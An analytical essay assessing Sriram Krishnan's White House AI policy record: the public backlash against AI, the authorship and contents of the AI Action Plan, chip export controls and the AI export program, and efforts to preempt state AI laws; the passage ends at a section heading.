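Some people who don't share Krishnan's politics agree with part of this. In March, Fortune (2026) argued that Sam Altman of OpenAI and other executives had created the problem by overhyping their technology while frightening people about their economic future. In *Dear AI Companies*, the computer scientist Newport argued that if the labs believe their warnings, they should stop building and try to stop everyone else; otherwise, they are making money from the anxiety of millions of people. Newport leaves out a third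 possibility, roughly Anthropic's position, that a company may think the technology is dangerous but expect others to build it anyway, and less carefully.

Such warnings can move the public. In September 2026 an Anthropic employee of four months warned that AI could end humanity. The warning got 142 million views on X, and many members of Congress called for new rules, according to Axios' *Behind the Curtain* (2026). But Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, and others had said similar things for years with much less effect, so the warnings alone can't explain why people were suddenly listening. The backlash was also well under way by then.

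The polls suggest that most people worry about more everyday problems than the disasters AI executives usually warn about. In a September 2025 Pew survey that Campbell cites, Americans expected AI to make people worse at thinking creatively, forming relationships, making difficult decisions and solving problems. Fortune (2025) listed other reasons for anxiety, including jobs, data centers near people's homes and the fear that a few companies would get all the benefits. Local opposition stopped at least 75 data center projects in the first three months of 2026, according to figures from the research group Data Center Watch that PYMNTS reported.

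Many Americans also want more caution than Krishnan does. Nearly 80 percent of Californians in a 2025 Carnegie Endowment poll agreed that safety should come before innovation in AI (CalMatters' *Trump's new order against AI regulation hits California especially hard*). This fits what some people in Washington told the Financial Times, that the administration's enthusiasm for deregulation had fed the backlash. If they are right, Krishnan would be partly responsible for it.

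In August 2026, Amodei agreed that the public had a negative view of AI but called it "fundamentally a crisis of trust" in companies, governments and the technology industry (Fortune, 2026). In a passage quoted by Willison (2026), he traced the distrust back decades and said that cheerful marketing would not fix it. He thought the fairest criticism of AI companies was that they had not yet delivered the benefits they promised. Amodei has an obvious interest in this explanation, because he is one of the people Krishnan's charge fits best. His warnings about white-collar jobs are among the most famous in the industry, although Fortune noted that he and Altman had softened their message as their companies prepared to go public.

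Krishnan is probably right that the industry's warnings made people more anxious about their jobs, but wrong to treat them as the main cause of the backlash. The polls measure what people fear and want, but not where those fears came from. Researchers could test this better by showing executives' warnings to a random half of a large group and something neutral to the other half, then comparing their opinions of AI some weeks later. They could also compare people who have seen such warnings with people who live near a planned data center. If people who have never heard an AI executive predict disaster distrust AI just as much, changing the message will not do much to reduce that distrust.

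## The AI Action Plan and how much of it was his work

When John Quinn suggested on *Law, disrupted* in July 2026 that the administration had flip-flopped on regulating AI, Krishnan told him to go back to the AI Action Plan. Krishnan joked that it made "dramatic thriller reading", said he was very proud of it, and pointed out that it had a lot about the risks of AI. The plan does address some serious dangers. Krishnan's share of the credit is less clear, because his former colleague Dean Ball says he wrote the plan.

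### How the plan was made

The plan replaced Executive Order 14110, the broad order on AI that President Biden signed on 30 October 2023. The order's most disputed provision required companies that trained very large models, using more than 10^26 computing operations, to tell the Commerce Department and share their safety test results.

A week after the plan came out, OSTP director Michael Kratsios said at the Center for Strategic and International Studies (CSIS) that some think tank had pulled this number "out of thin air". He said more than 33 models had already passed the limit (CSIS, *Unpacking the White House AI Action Plan with OSTP Director Michael Kratsios*, 2025). His criticism is fair, since the number went out of date quickly. But Biden's order let the Commerce Department change it, and companies above the limit only had to report to the government, not ask for permission.

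Trump canceled Biden's order through Executive Order 14148, within hours of taking office on 20 January 2025. That executive order rescinded 78 of Biden's orders and memoranda, by Trump's count in the White House's *Additional Rescissions of Harmful Executive Orders and Actions* (2025). He formally reported the repeal to the House of Representatives on 17 March, in the White House's *House Document 119-28* (2025). Krishnan joined the government on the day of the repeal, so he could only have influenced it during the transition.

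On 23 January Trump signed Executive Order 14179, which required an AI action plan within 180 days. It assigned the plan to the assistant to the president for science and technology (Kratsios), the special adviser for AI and crypto (Sacks) and the national security adviser. According to the text in the Benton Institute's *Removing Barriers to American Leadership in Artificial Intelligence*, they had to coordinate with the president's economic and domestic policy advisers, the budget director and any agency heads they thought relevant. The order gave no role to Krishnan's post. The White House published the plan on 23 July, a day after the deadline.

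In February OSTP asked the public what the plan should contain. Kratsios had wondered whether anyone would notice a request from such an obscure office, but it drew about 10,000 responses, from AI companies, banks, civil society groups and Hollywood stars. Brookings' *What to make of the Trump administration’s AI Action Plan* (2025) puts the number at over 10,000.

The comments had some effect. In Statecraft's *How to Write the AI Action Plan*, an interview he gave soon after leaving the government, Ball said he had found a small share of them extremely useful, especially detailed proposals on electricity for data centers. Dairy farmers' groups also wrote in, but Ball dropped the idea of a section on agriculture because he didn't have enough proposals he was confident in. Large companies had more success. Georgetown University's Center for Security and Emerging Technology (CSET) noted that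 the recommendation to consider a state's AI laws when giving out federal money seemed close to what several of them had asked for.

OSTP got the job of drafting the plan two or three days into the administration. Ball joined the office in mid-April, according to MeriTalk, a news site that covers government technology. He said that by late April the text was about 75 percent the same as the published version. He spent most of the next two and a half months getting agencies to agree to it.

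The White House usually sends a draft like this to every agency with an interest in it, and the agencies send back comments until they can all accept the text. Ball thought the plan would leak or get stuck if the whole government could comment on all of it, so he sent each agency only the recommendations that concerned it, with the paragraph that introduced them. He ran 20 to 40 of these reviews at the same time, and used AI to simulate agencies' objections so that he could prepare answers. Other White House offices got the full text about a month before publication. If two agencies wanted opposite changes, whoever "held the pen" decided between them, and Ball said he held it himself for most of the process.

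Trump presented the plan on 23 July at an event with Vance and five cabinet secretaries. He also signed three executive orders, covering the language models that agencies buy, permits for data centers, and exports of American AI. The orders bind agencies, while the plan, which Ball called a "should" document with no "shalls", is only advice.

### The three pillars

The White House's *America's AI Action Plan* (2025) sets out 30 objectives under three "pillars": innovation, infrastructure, and international diplomacy and security. Each objective has a short explanation and a list of recommended actions, many assigned to a named agency. On the day the plan was published, Ball wrote in a post of the same name in his newsletter, Hyperdimensional, that agencies could take these steps over one to three years with their existing funding and legal powers.

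The innovation pillar is mostly about removing rules and getting people to use AI. The White House told OSTP to ask businesses and the public which federal regulations were holding AI back. It told the General Services Administration (GSA), which buys goods and services for the rest of the government, to build a "procurement toolbox" that would let any agency choose among several AI models.

The recommendation on biased models came closest to becoming a legal duty. The White House wanted agencies to buy language models only from developers who keep them objective and free from "top-down ideological bias", which means that officials who buy software have to decide whether a model is neutral. Trump put this requirement into one of the three executive orders. According to the law firm Akin's *White House Issues Long-Awaited AI Action Plan and Accompanying Executive Orders*, the Office of Management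 and Budget had 120 days to write guidance, and agencies then had 90 days to adopt procedures to follow it.

Caleb Withers of the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), a think tank, expected this to be a hard job for civil servants. In *America's AI Action Plan* (2025), a copy of the plan with comments by CNAS researchers, he pointed out that a model needs some understanding of climate science to advise on future weather. Models also pick up political leanings from their training data that no one at the company chose. The words "top-down" could limit the rule to slants that a developer put in on purpose, but an official can't easily tell from a model's answers which slants those are.

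The infrastructure pillar covers data centers, electricity, chip factories and the people who build them. Federal law requires agencies to study the environmental effects of many projects before approving them, which can take years. The White House recommended new exemptions from these reviews for data center work that normally does little environmental harm. It also recommended that more data centers use FAST-41, a federal program that coordinates permits for large projects. Trump's Executive Order 14318 then directed agencies to carry out both recommendations and to make federal land available.

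Ball did not think land was the main obstacle. He deliberately emphasized it less than Biden had, partly because many people would see data centers on public land as a gift to distant billionaires. Kratsios was more worried about workers. The head of a company building a huge data center in Texas had told him the company was flying in electricians from more than 40 states. Under the plan, the Labor and Commerce Departments are to identify the trades in shortest supply, and the Labor Department is to expand apprenticeships in them.

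Under the diplomacy and security pillar, the Commerce Department had to collect proposals from groups of companies for packages of American AI to sell abroad. The third executive order was also about these export packages. The State and Commerce Departments had to oppose burdensome AI rules in international organizations. The pillar also contains the two objectives that deal most directly with dangerous models.

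### What the plan does about risk

Four of the 30 objectives are mainly about understanding or limiting what AI models might do. Several others cover cybersecurity and responding to accidents. Kratsios told CSIS that risk was "one important point within the action plan" but "not front and center". He thought the Biden administration had made it the center of everything.

The AI Action Plan said that the most powerful models might soon create new national security risks, including help with cyberattacks and with chemical, biological and nuclear weapons. It put the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), part of the Commerce Department, in charge of testing for these risks. The Biden administration had founded CAISI as the AI Safety Institute, and the plan kept it even though some people in Washington had wanted to get rid of it.

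To test whether a model could help someone make a biological weapon, Kratsios said, an expert in that field tries to get dangerous answers out of it. The process is slow, and the result depends on the expert. The government's national laboratories employ such experts, and Kratsios wanted CAISI to develop better and more standard ways to measure what models can do.

The biosecurity section covers companies that make DNA to order. Scientists use them routinely, but someone could also order parts of a dangerous virus. The White House recommended that every institution with federal research funding buy only from suppliers that screen orders and check who their customers are. It wanted the government to enforce this rather than take people's word that they had complied. It also asked OSTP to help suppliers share information about suspicious customers, since someone turned away by one supplier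 could otherwise try another.

The AI Action Plan said that developers often cannot explain why a model produced a particular output, which makes the model risky to use where lives are at stake. It recommended a research program on interpretability (the study of how a model arrives at its answers), on controlling AI systems, and on making them harder to trick. The Defense Advanced Research Projects Agency (DARPA), which funds military research, would lead the program.

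Krishnan is therefore right that the plan takes some risks seriously, but its strictest safety measure applies to laboratories that buy DNA. The plan does not require AI companies to do anything before they release a model. CAISI tests models "in partnership with" their developers, who can refuse. Biden's reporting rule was the main federal requirement of this kind, and the plan put nothing in its place.

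The American Enterprise Institute (AEI), a conservative think tank, published a good criticism of the part on interpretability. It argued that a government that wants to speed up the use of AI must also speed up efforts to understand it, and that one partnership among three agencies lacked "the urgency and scale" the problem required. This criticism is hard to dismiss as coming from people who want to stop AI. The White House itself had called the problem serious, then recommended a research program of no stated size, a hackathon and a place in a future research strategy.

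### Who wrote it

Krishnan has described his part as "architecting and publishing" the plan. In his Milken Institute biography he is "a key architect" of it, and journalists have called him an author, a co-author and the lead drafter.

The plan's three signatories were Kratsios, Sacks and Secretary of State Marco Rubio, who was also serving as national security adviser. They held the three offices that Trump had named in his January order. They were responsible for the plan but did not necessarily write it. Rubio took over as national security adviser at the start of May, when, by Ball's account, about three quarters of the text was already in place.

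On the day of publication, Ball also wrote that the plan was "authored by" Kratsios, Sacks and Rubio, but a staff member could be expected to say this about his bosses. After he left, he told Statecraft, "I wrote the plan." The Revolving Door Project, a watchdog group that follows officials' ties to business, calls him the plan's "primary author", and a biography published by the National Cryptologic Foundation calls him the "primary staff drafter". Both descriptions may just repeat what Ball has said about himself, so they add little to his account.

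That account is still the best evidence available. Ball has an interest in taking credit, as Krishnan does, but Ball explained in detail how he divided up the text, who saw it when, and how he settled disagreements. Krishnan has said nothing comparable in public. In the *Law, disrupted* interview, he did not describe any section as his. He said that Trump "gave us four to five months" to come up with the plan, a month or two less than the order allowed.

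Ball did not mention Krishnan in the Statecraft interview, and neither did Kratsios at CSIS. This is weak evidence that little of the plan was Krishnan's work, since nobody asked either of them about him. When Ball announced his departure on 11 August 2025, he thanked Kratsios, Sacks and Krishnan by name. This suggests that Ball and Krishnan worked together, but only weakly, because Ball also thanked everyone else in the administration.

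Krishnan could have contributed a good deal to the plan. OSTP had the assignment for almost three months before Ball arrived, and Krishnan was there from the first day. Ball's draft was far along within about two weeks of his arrival. He said he had done most of the research before he joined, which may explain the speed, but he may also have inherited an outline or notes from colleagues. Sacks, one of the three officials in charge, worked only part-time, and Krishnan probably handled some of his share. Krishnan also stayed for eleven months after publication, while Ball left within three weeks. Ball thought that carrying out the plan would be harder than writing it.

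The plan favors light regulation, open-weight models and exports. Krishnan shared these views with the people around him, so they don't help much in deciding who wrote it. Kratsios traced the export idea to his own work in Trump's first term, when he spent much of his time trying to persuade other governments to replace equipment from Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company. He found that they wanted a complete package at a good price, which American companies weren't offering.

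The public record shows only that Krishnan was a senior adviser in the office that wrote the plan and that he says he was closely involved. Unless Ball's account is badly wrong, Krishnan was not the lead drafter. He may have been a co-author, but nobody has yet pointed to a passage he wrote. "Architect" is vague enough to fit anyone who took part in the important meetings.

Better evidence of Krishnan's role probably exists. OSTP, unlike many White House offices, is subject to the Freedom of Information Act, so a journalist could request drafts and emails from the first half of 2025. The government can withhold internal deliberations, but even a list of who commented on each draft would help.

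### Reactions in 2025

Ball had expected critics to attack the plan from every direction, and the fairly warm reception surprised him. He thought this reception made agencies more eager to take part.

Gregory Allen, an AI researcher at CSIS who had worked on AI at the Pentagon, made the best case for the plan. He said that a typical government strategy is a wish list, while this one said what the government would do and accepted tradeoffs. He particularly liked the proposal to have intelligence agencies help catch chip smugglers. The agencies had helped enforce export controls during the Cold War but stopped in the 1990s. No single department could have ordered them to start again, so this was a good use of the White House's power to make agencies work together. Allen was on friendly terms with Kratsios, whom he was interviewing, but the argument is sound.

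Other praise is less informative. Aaron Levie, chief executive of the software company Box, called the plan "quite strong" in a collection of supportive statements published by the White House and preserved by the American Presidency Project. The Foundation for American Innovation, a think tank that Ball rejoined in August, welcomed the plan's support for scientific datasets and automated laboratories, which matched the foundation's own recommendations.

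The National Taxpayers Union, which campaigns for lower taxes and spending, complained that the plan relied too much on subsidies and partnerships with industry, which could waste money or reward companies with political connections. That worry is reasonable for chip factories and data centers, but the plan could not create new subsidies on its own because Congress controls spending.

Vivek Chilukuri of CNAS noticed a tension between the administration's talk of American "dominance" and its request that allies build on American technology. Some of those allies were already nervous about depending on American cloud companies. There is a similar tension in the plan's promises to workers. The introduction says that AI will complement Americans' work, not replace it, but a few pages later the plan assigns the Labor Department to retrain people who lose their jobs to AI.

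The Partnership on AI, a nonprofit whose members include technology companies and civil society groups, thought it was still unclear how agencies would carry out many of the plan's recommendations. This was the easiest criticism to check later.

### What agencies had done by August 2026

The fullest check on the plan's implementation is *America's AI Action Plan After One Year* (2026), an audit by the Wilson Center, a Washington think tank, of progress as of 27 August 2026. CSET's tracker, last updated in November 2025, lists the agencies responsible for each action but does not show whether they had finished (CSET, 2025).

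The Wilson Center counted 103 recommendations in the plan. Officials usually say "more than 90", and the total depends on how one divides them. One recommendation, on building national security tests, appears twice, word for word. Agencies had completed seven, partly carried out 54 and were working on nine. The auditors could not verify the remaining 33 from public information, but agencies may have acted on some of them, since some of the work involves intelligence agencies.

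| Recommendation | Position in August 2026 |
|---|---|
| Ask which federal rules hold AI back | OSTP published its request in September 2025 |
| Build a procurement toolbox for AI | GSA has one in use |
| Speed up permits for data centers | Two projects are in the FAST-41 program |
| Offer federal land for data centers | The Energy Department has chosen four sites; a company is negotiating a lease for a data center in South Carolina |
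| Test models for national security risks | CAISI has published several evaluations of Chinese models, one of them a preliminary study with Britain's AI Security Institute |
| Create a financial market for computing power | The government has not created one; Nvidia and six financial institutions have announced plans for private versions |
| Enforce screening of DNA orders | The auditors found no new government-wide rule |

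Agencies did best at the tasks they could finish by publishing a document or opening a website. They made less progress on anything that depended on construction, money from Congress or agreements with companies. For example, the Energy Department had offered about $1.9 billion for better power lines, but the auditors found no sign yet that utilities had delivered new capacity. The Partnership on AI's doubts were partly justified on this point.

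Kratsios had told CSIS that he would track how long projects take to get from a first application to approval and the start of construction, which is a good measure of the infrastructure pillar. A year later, the Wilson Center found no measurable reduction in permitting times that it could attribute to the plan. It blamed this mostly on how difficult building in America has become. A year is a short time for projects of this size, but the plan can't yet be called a success by Kratsios's measure.

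Figures for the use of AI inside the government look better. GovCIO's *One Year Later* reports that GenAI.mil, a Pentagon service that started in December 2025, had passed 1.5 million users by June 2026. That is very fast growth, but the number of users doesn't show how much the service helps them. The Government Accountability Office, which audits federal agencies for Congress, also found that GSA and three other agencies did not keep systematic track of what they had learned from buying AI.

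Some of the progress would probably have happened anyway. The Energy Department identified 16 possible sites for data centers in April 2025, three months before the plan came out. The auditors say a program that gives researchers access to powerful computers has reached more than 600 research teams, but that program also began before Trump returned to office.

Biosecurity is the weakest part of the plan's record on risk. Under a 2024 framework, researchers with federal funding must already buy DNA from suppliers who attest that they screen their orders. The plan was supposed to replace this reliance on suppliers' word with enforcement. The Wilson Center found no sign of that enforcement or of a system for suppliers to share information about suspicious customers, though some of the work may not be public. OSTP was responsible for setting up the information-sharing system. Krishnan worked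 there for the first eight months after the plan was published. Biosecurity was probably not his responsibility, but he could cite the plan's passage on it when people say the administration ignored the dangers of AI.

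## Selling American AI abroad: his case and the case for tighter export controls

Krishnan wanted as many countries as possible to run their AI on American chips and models. President Biden's officials also wanted to sell chips, but they worried more about who would end up using them, and in their last week in office they published a worldwide rule to control that. The Trump administration dropped the rule in May 2025 and offered export packages instead. In November 2026, after Krishnan had left, it brought back some of the controls.

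### The diffusion rule

Biden's rule, the Framework for Artificial Intelligence Diffusion, came out on 15 January 2025 and sorted countries into three groups. Eighteen close allies, including Britain, France and Japan, could buy advanced chips almost without limit, while China, Russia and other countries under American arms embargoes could buy almost none. Every other country was limited to the equivalent of about 50,000 Nvidia H100 chips through 2027, though small orders did not count toward the limit and companies that met strict security standards could get more.

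The middle group included Poland, Israel, India and Singapore. The ambassadors who complained to Krishnan in Paris in February 2025 had a reasonable complaint, at least if they came from countries like Poland, a NATO member with a limit that neighboring Germany did not have. But the limits had not yet stopped any sales, because companies had until 15 May to comply. The comparison with what an American teenager could buy was also weak, because individual consumers do not buy thousands of data center chips.

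Two days before that deadline, the Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS), which runs export controls, announced that it would not enforce the rule. Morrison Foerster's *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule Targeting GPU Remote Access* (2026), a law firm's guide, mentions protests from industry and American allies. BIS promised a replacement but did not formally cancel the old rule for another 18 months, and companies were unsure which parts of it still applied.

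| Buyer's country | Start of January 2025 | Diffusion rule (never enforced) | Since 19 November 2026 |
|---|---|---|---|
| France | No license needed | No national limit | No license needed |
| Poland | No license needed | License, within a national limit | No license needed |
| Singapore | No license needed | License, within a national limit | License, unless the buyer or its parent company is American |
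| United Arab Emirates | License | License, within a national limit | License |

The table leaves out data centers that do a lot of work for Chinese companies. Under the 2026 rule, these data centers need a license wherever they are.

### The export program

On 23 July 2025 Trump signed Executive Order 14320, which gave the Commerce Department 90 days to set up a program for exporting the American AI stack. The department launched it on the deadline, 21 October, according to Baker Botts' *U.S. Launches American AI Exports Program*. In November it gave companies more time to comment, at their request, according to the International Trade Administration's *Press Releases* (2025). It did not open applications until 1 April 2026, and closed them on 30 June, Krishnan's last day.

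To apply, a group of companies assembles a package covering every layer of the stack: hardware, data, models, security and applications. The commerce secretary chooses among the packages after consulting the secretaries of state, war and energy and the director of OSTP, according to Steptoe's *Department of Commerce Launches American AI Exports Program* (2025). American diplomats then offer the chosen packages to foreign governments and companies from what the Commerce Department calls a "menu". The sellers get faster review of their export licenses, referrals for federal loans and help from American officials in talks with foreign governments.

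The department received 78 applications. David Fogel, a Commerce official, said this was three times what it had expected, according to IANS's *US AI Export Program Sees 78 Applications in China Tech Race* (2026). Officials also worried that they had too few staff for the work. *Salesforce joins the American SI Exports list of 33 consortia* (Stan, 2026) reported that the department named the first 33 groups on 16 November 2026. ("SI" stands for "Super Intelligence", which Trump has ordered federal agencies to write instead of "artificial intelligence".) From 30 November, companies could also apply for help with a single deal without offering the whole stack.

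Foreign buyers do not have to choose any of the program's 33 packages, and the large chip deals with Gulf countries came from separate negotiations. In June, Winter-Levy and Tawil (2026) warned in *It's Not too Late to Fix the AI Exports Program* that the program could end up approving deals that companies would have pursued anyway. Salesforce, for example, says its technology already supports government work in more than 30 countries, so if another country buys its package, it will be hard to know whether the program made any difference. The best evidence that it did would be a country that was about to buy from Huawei and changed its mind because of American financing or a faster license.

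### Paris, the Gulf, Britain and India

Krishnan made his first trip three weeks into the job, to the Paris summit in February 2025. The trip produced no agreement on chips. Vice President Vance warned other governments against heavy regulation, and the United States and Britain declined to sign the summit's declaration. The ambassadors' complaints seem to have made Krishnan more certain that Biden's chip policy was a mistake.

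The Gulf trip in May 2025 had much larger results. Krishnan joined a technology delegation that traveled ahead of Trump, and took part in talks with Crown Prince Mohammed bin Salman of Saudi Arabia. He explained, "We want American A.I. to spread." BIS announced the end of the diffusion rule on 13 May, the day Trump landed in Riyadh. That week, Humain, a Saudi state-backed AI company, announced large purchases from Nvidia, and the United States and the United Arab Emirates (UAE) announced a plan for an enormous data center campus in Abu Dhabi.

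The chips took longer. Gulf countries had needed licenses for advanced chips since 2023, under an earlier rule that Trump left in place. In November 2025, the Commerce Department approved the equivalent of up to 35,000 of Nvidia's best chips for Humain and the same number for G42, an AI company in the UAE. It also announced $20 billion in commercial deals with Saudi Arabia. A year later, the U.S. Department of Commerce's *Commerce Department Announces SI Partnership Deal with Qatar* (2026) described a similar agreement that allows exports of "tens of billions of dollars" of chips to Qatar. Krishnan had left government almost five months earlier, but the deal follows the approach he had helped promote.

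Krishnan's connection to Trump's state visit to Britain in September 2025 is much weaker. While King Charles was hosting Trump at Windsor on 17 September, Krishnan was on stage at a conference in Washington. The next day the two governments signed a Technology Prosperity Deal, a non-binding plan to cooperate on AI, quantum computing and nuclear power. American technology companies announced large investments in British data centers at the same time. In December the United States suspended work on the deal because of wider trade disagreements.

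In February 2026 Krishnan joined the delegation Kratsios led to the AI Impact Summit in New Delhi, where he encouraged India to use the American stack. India joined Pax Silica, an American-led group of countries that cooperate on supplies of chips and minerals. Joining mattered for relations with India, which had been in the middle group under Biden's chip export rule, but it was a statement of intent and did not commit India to buying American AI.

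The Gulf deals are the strongest evidence for Krishnan's second listed accomplishment, spreading American AI. He attended some of the talks, but Trump made the political agreements, companies signed the contracts and the Commerce Department issued the licenses.

### Why he measures the race by market share

Krishnan's case starts from the assumption that other countries will buy AI from someone. If the United States refuses to sell to them, they will turn to Huawei's chips and free Chinese models, even if these are somewhat worse. Their engineers will then learn to use Chinese tools, and their companies will build products that run on them. By the time the United States is willing to sell, switching will be expensive. The money from the chip sales will also have funded the next generation of Chinese chips instead of American ones.

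On this view, the United States needs other countries to use its AI, in addition to having the best model. At the POLITICO summit in September 2025, Krishnan said the rest of the world should run on American chips and models, not Chinese ones, as Broadband Breakfast reported. He gave the UAE agreement as an example because it commits the country's partners to buying American chips for US-aligned data centers.

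Krishnan applied a version of the argument to China. In April 2025 the Trump administration had stopped Nvidia from selling China the H20, a weaker chip that the company had designed to stay within American export limits. The administration reversed the decision in July, and in August Nvidia and its rival AMD agreed to give the government 15 percent of their revenue from selling such chips to China. Krishnan said that the United States was selling China only older technology, and not enough of it to matter. He pointed out that Elon Musk alone had about 500,000 of Nvidia's much better Blackwell chips and planned to have a million by early 2026. He also argued that money Chinese companies spent on H20s would not go to Huawei, which would slow Huawei's progress.

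China's government seems to have taken this last point seriously. In September 2025 it told its large technology companies to stop buying certain Nvidia chips, and Axios suggested that Krishnan's reasoning might be why. If the government had thought American chips only helped its AI companies, it would have had little reason to turn them away.

Axios also objected that if more money helps Huawei build faster, it would help Nvidia too, and the White House's 15 percent charge was taking money from Nvidia.

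### The case for tighter controls

Amodei, of Anthropic, gave the opposing argument at the same Washington conference as Krishnan. Axios' *Race with China divides AI leaders, policymakers* (2025) quotes him saying that selling these chips to China was "mortgaging our future as a country". He thought better chips might be the only advantage the United States still had.

China has plenty of engineers, electricity and data. New methods spread quickly because researchers publish them and change jobs. Companies can also copy some of a rival's progress through distillation, training a model on a stronger model's answers. Chips are harder to copy. China cannot buy the most advanced chipmaking machines, so its factories produce fewer and worse chips. Chips are also physical objects, so officials can count them and customs officers can seize them.

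There is good evidence that the chip shortage matters. In testimony to a House committee on China in April 2026, Kyle Chan said that China's best models were still several months or more behind the best American ones, and that export controls and a lack of money were holding back its AI companies. Brookings' *Competing AI strategies for the US and China* describes how these companies try to compensate. Many of their models save computing power by using only a small part of the network for each word fragment. DeepSeek and Moonshot AI have also found ways for a model to keep track of long texts that use less computing power. Companies with enough chips would have less reason to work so hard on efficiency. But the gap is only some months, so controls have slowed Chinese companies without stopping them.

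Supporters of controls also think market share is the wrong measure. Krishnan counted chips and models together, but the two can move in opposite directions. Suppose a Chinese company rents Nvidia chips in Malaysia, trains a model on them and gives the model away, and thousands of businesses in Brazil start using it. America's share of the chip market would rise, but its share of the model market would fall. DeepSeek is a real example. It said it trained the model behind its breakthrough on the H800, a chip Nvidia had made for China and sold there legally until the Biden administration banned it in October 2023.

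Krishnan could reply that selling chips to allies is a different matter, and few supporters of tighter controls would disagree. Lisa Su, AMD's chief executive, wants to spread American technology but said that the most advanced chips should remain under export controls. AMD has a financial interest in selling the rest. The disagreement is mostly about older chips for China and what happens to chips in countries where Chinese companies do business.

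Both sides can claim the Gulf as a success because of what happened with G42. During Biden's presidency, when the company wanted American chips and a partnership with Microsoft, it agreed to remove its Huawei equipment. American technology replaced Chinese technology, as Krishnan would have hoped, but American officials could ask for this only because G42 needed a license.

### Better chips for China, and smuggling

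In December 2025 Trump said that Nvidia could sell China the H200 in return for 25 percent of the revenue. The H200 was older than the Blackwell chips that American companies were buying, but roughly six times as powerful as the H20. Krishnan could no longer argue, as he had in September, that the chips on offer were too weak to worry about.

On the same day, the Justice Department announced that it had broken up a network accused of smuggling at least $160 million worth of H100 and H200 chips to China. Prosecutors were treating a chip as a danger to national security just as the president was allowing its sale. The case also shows that chips were getting past the controls and that Chinese buyers wanted them enough to break the law.

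A much larger suspected case involves Megaspeed, a Singapore data center company. It made $12 billion in deals for Nvidia chips, some of which may have gone to China, according to reports cited in *Commerce moves to place new restrictions on sale of AI chips abroad* (Johnson, 2026). House Democrats have requested records to find out whether officials mishandled the investigation, according to *U.S. Tightens AI Chip Access Rules as Lawmakers Probe Megaspeed Case* (EconoTimes, 2026).

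Smuggling is an argument for better enforcement, but whether the controls are worth having depends partly on how much is smuggled. The controls are working fairly well if smugglers supply a tenth of what China would otherwise buy, but if they supply most of it, American companies are losing sales for little benefit. Nobody outside the intelligence agencies has a reliable figure.

### The November 2026 rule

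Chinese companies do not have to smuggle chips if they can rent them. Until recently, a data center in Malaysia could buy Nvidia chips legally and let a Chinese AI company use them over the internet. The chips never entered China, and BIS had not clearly banned the practice.

Since 19 November 2026, the Bureau of Industry and Security's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) has required sellers to get a license if they know that the chips will go to a data center, anywhere in the world, that provides a lot of computing power to companies headquartered in China or another embargoed country. The threshold is equivalent to about 750 H100s, far below Musk's 500,000 chips. Data centers that already serve such customers have 90 days to get a license. The rule exempts the systems that online shops and social media companies use to recommend products and posts.

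BIS also requires licenses for chips going to Indonesia, Malaysia, Singapore, Thailand and Brazil, because it thinks chips sold there are more likely than usual to end up elsewhere. All five were in the middle group under the diffusion rule, which the same document formally cancels. The new controls are narrower than Biden's, with no national limits and no new requirements for most of the world. But in 2025 the Trump administration had seemed to reject the idea that exports to a friendly country may need a license because of what happens to the chips afterward.

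The rule may have come from outside the Commerce Department, which issued it. The Bureau of Industry and Security's *BIS Issues Rule Addressing Remote Access to American Super Intelligence Technology* (2026) describes it as written "by and at the direction of" the Treasury and the National Security Council. Commerce named its 33 export groups on the day it filed the rule, so it was promoting American AI abroad while restricting it. The two policies are compatible if the restrictions mainly affect Chinese customers.

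Ong Kian Ming, a former deputy trade minister of Malaysia, told Bloomberg that the rule would reduce demand for AI computing in Southeast Asia's data centers, the Korean outlet iNews24 reported (Park, 2026). A few days earlier, Malaysia had said it was considering a law to supervise data centers and their use of advanced chips. Malaysia may get licenses more easily if that law keeps chips away from Chinese companies.

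### Chinese models abroad

Krishnan suggested measuring market share in tokens, and OpenRouter, a marketplace where developers choose among hundreds of models, publishes such figures. Chinese open-weight models went from almost nothing in late 2024 to more than half of all tokens there by mid-2026, according to Wing's *China's Open-Weight Takeover*. The marketplace grew about fourfold in a year. Much of the growth came from programming, which Chinese models do well and cheaply.

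By Krishnan's own measure, this is a bad result for his time in office. But OpenRouter is a poor sample of global AI use. Activant Capital, an investment firm, points out that its users are mostly startups and experimenters, while large companies usually buy directly from the big cloud providers. The firm estimates that OpenRouter handles 5 to 10 percent of the world's tokens. It also reports that Fireworks, a competitor, says it handles about nine times as many as OpenRouter. If both figures were right, Fireworks would handle around half of the world's tokens or more, which is very hard to believe, so OpenRouter's share is probably below that estimate.

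Both sides can cite the rise of Chinese models to support their case. Krishnan's call for better American open-weight models makes sense because export licensing cannot stop people from downloading free Chinese ones. Axios' *AI's manifesto war* (2026) reports that in July 2026 Amodei called for tighter controls on the chips and distillation that help China build such models. The two proposals do not conflict, and the United States could try both.

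### What would settle the argument

The debate over chip sales to China depends most on whether Huawei can sell every AI chip it makes. If it can, each H200 that Nvidia sells there takes no business from Huawei and gives China one more chip. Krishnan's argument would then fail, at least until Huawei's factories catch up with demand. If Huawei has chips left over because customers prefer Nvidia's, he is right that American sales cost it money, but policymakers would still have to weigh that against what Chinese companies do with the better chips.

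The November rule should provide some evidence on the rest of the dispute. Amodei's side will look right if Chinese companies that lose their rented chips release their next models late or fall further behind the best American ones. Krishnan's case will look better if those models come out on time and data centers in Malaysia and Thailand start to fill with Huawei chips.

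## Replacing state AI laws with one national rule

The third accomplishment Krishnan lists is the executive order on a national AI framework, which Trump signed on 11 December 2025. Congress had declined twice that year to override state AI laws, and Trump did what he could without legislation. A year later, states are still passing such laws, and the administration has yet to win a court ruling against one.

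### Why Congress refused in 2025

In May 2025 the House passed Trump's tax and spending bill, which included a ten-year ban on enforcing most state AI laws. Republican senators tied the ban to federal broadband money, because a budget bill can only contain measures that affect the budget. On 1 July the Senate voted 99 to 1 to remove the ban from the bill.

The vote understated support for the ban. Senator Marsha Blackburn, a Tennessee Republican, had negotiated a compromise with Ted Cruz, who chairs the Senate Commerce Committee. It would have cut the ban to five years and exempted laws that protect children or performers' voices. But the exemption covered only laws that did not put an "undue or disproportionate burden" on AI, and critics warned that companies could claim this about almost any law that imposed real duties. Blackburn gave up on the compromise and led the effort to remove the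 ban. Once it was clear she would win, most of the ban's supporters voted with her.

She argued that Congress should not block the states' protections before passing its own. Tennessee, for example, already had a law against using AI to copy a singer's voice without permission, and the ban would have blocked such laws without replacing them.

House Republicans tried again in November, this time through the annual defense bill, which Congress almost always passes. *Moratoriums and Federal Preemption of State Artificial Intelligence Laws Pose Serious Risks* (Alvarez, 2025) reports that Trump supported the attempt on social media. The Republicans dropped the idea in early December, and Trump signed his order soon afterward.

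### What the order told agencies to do

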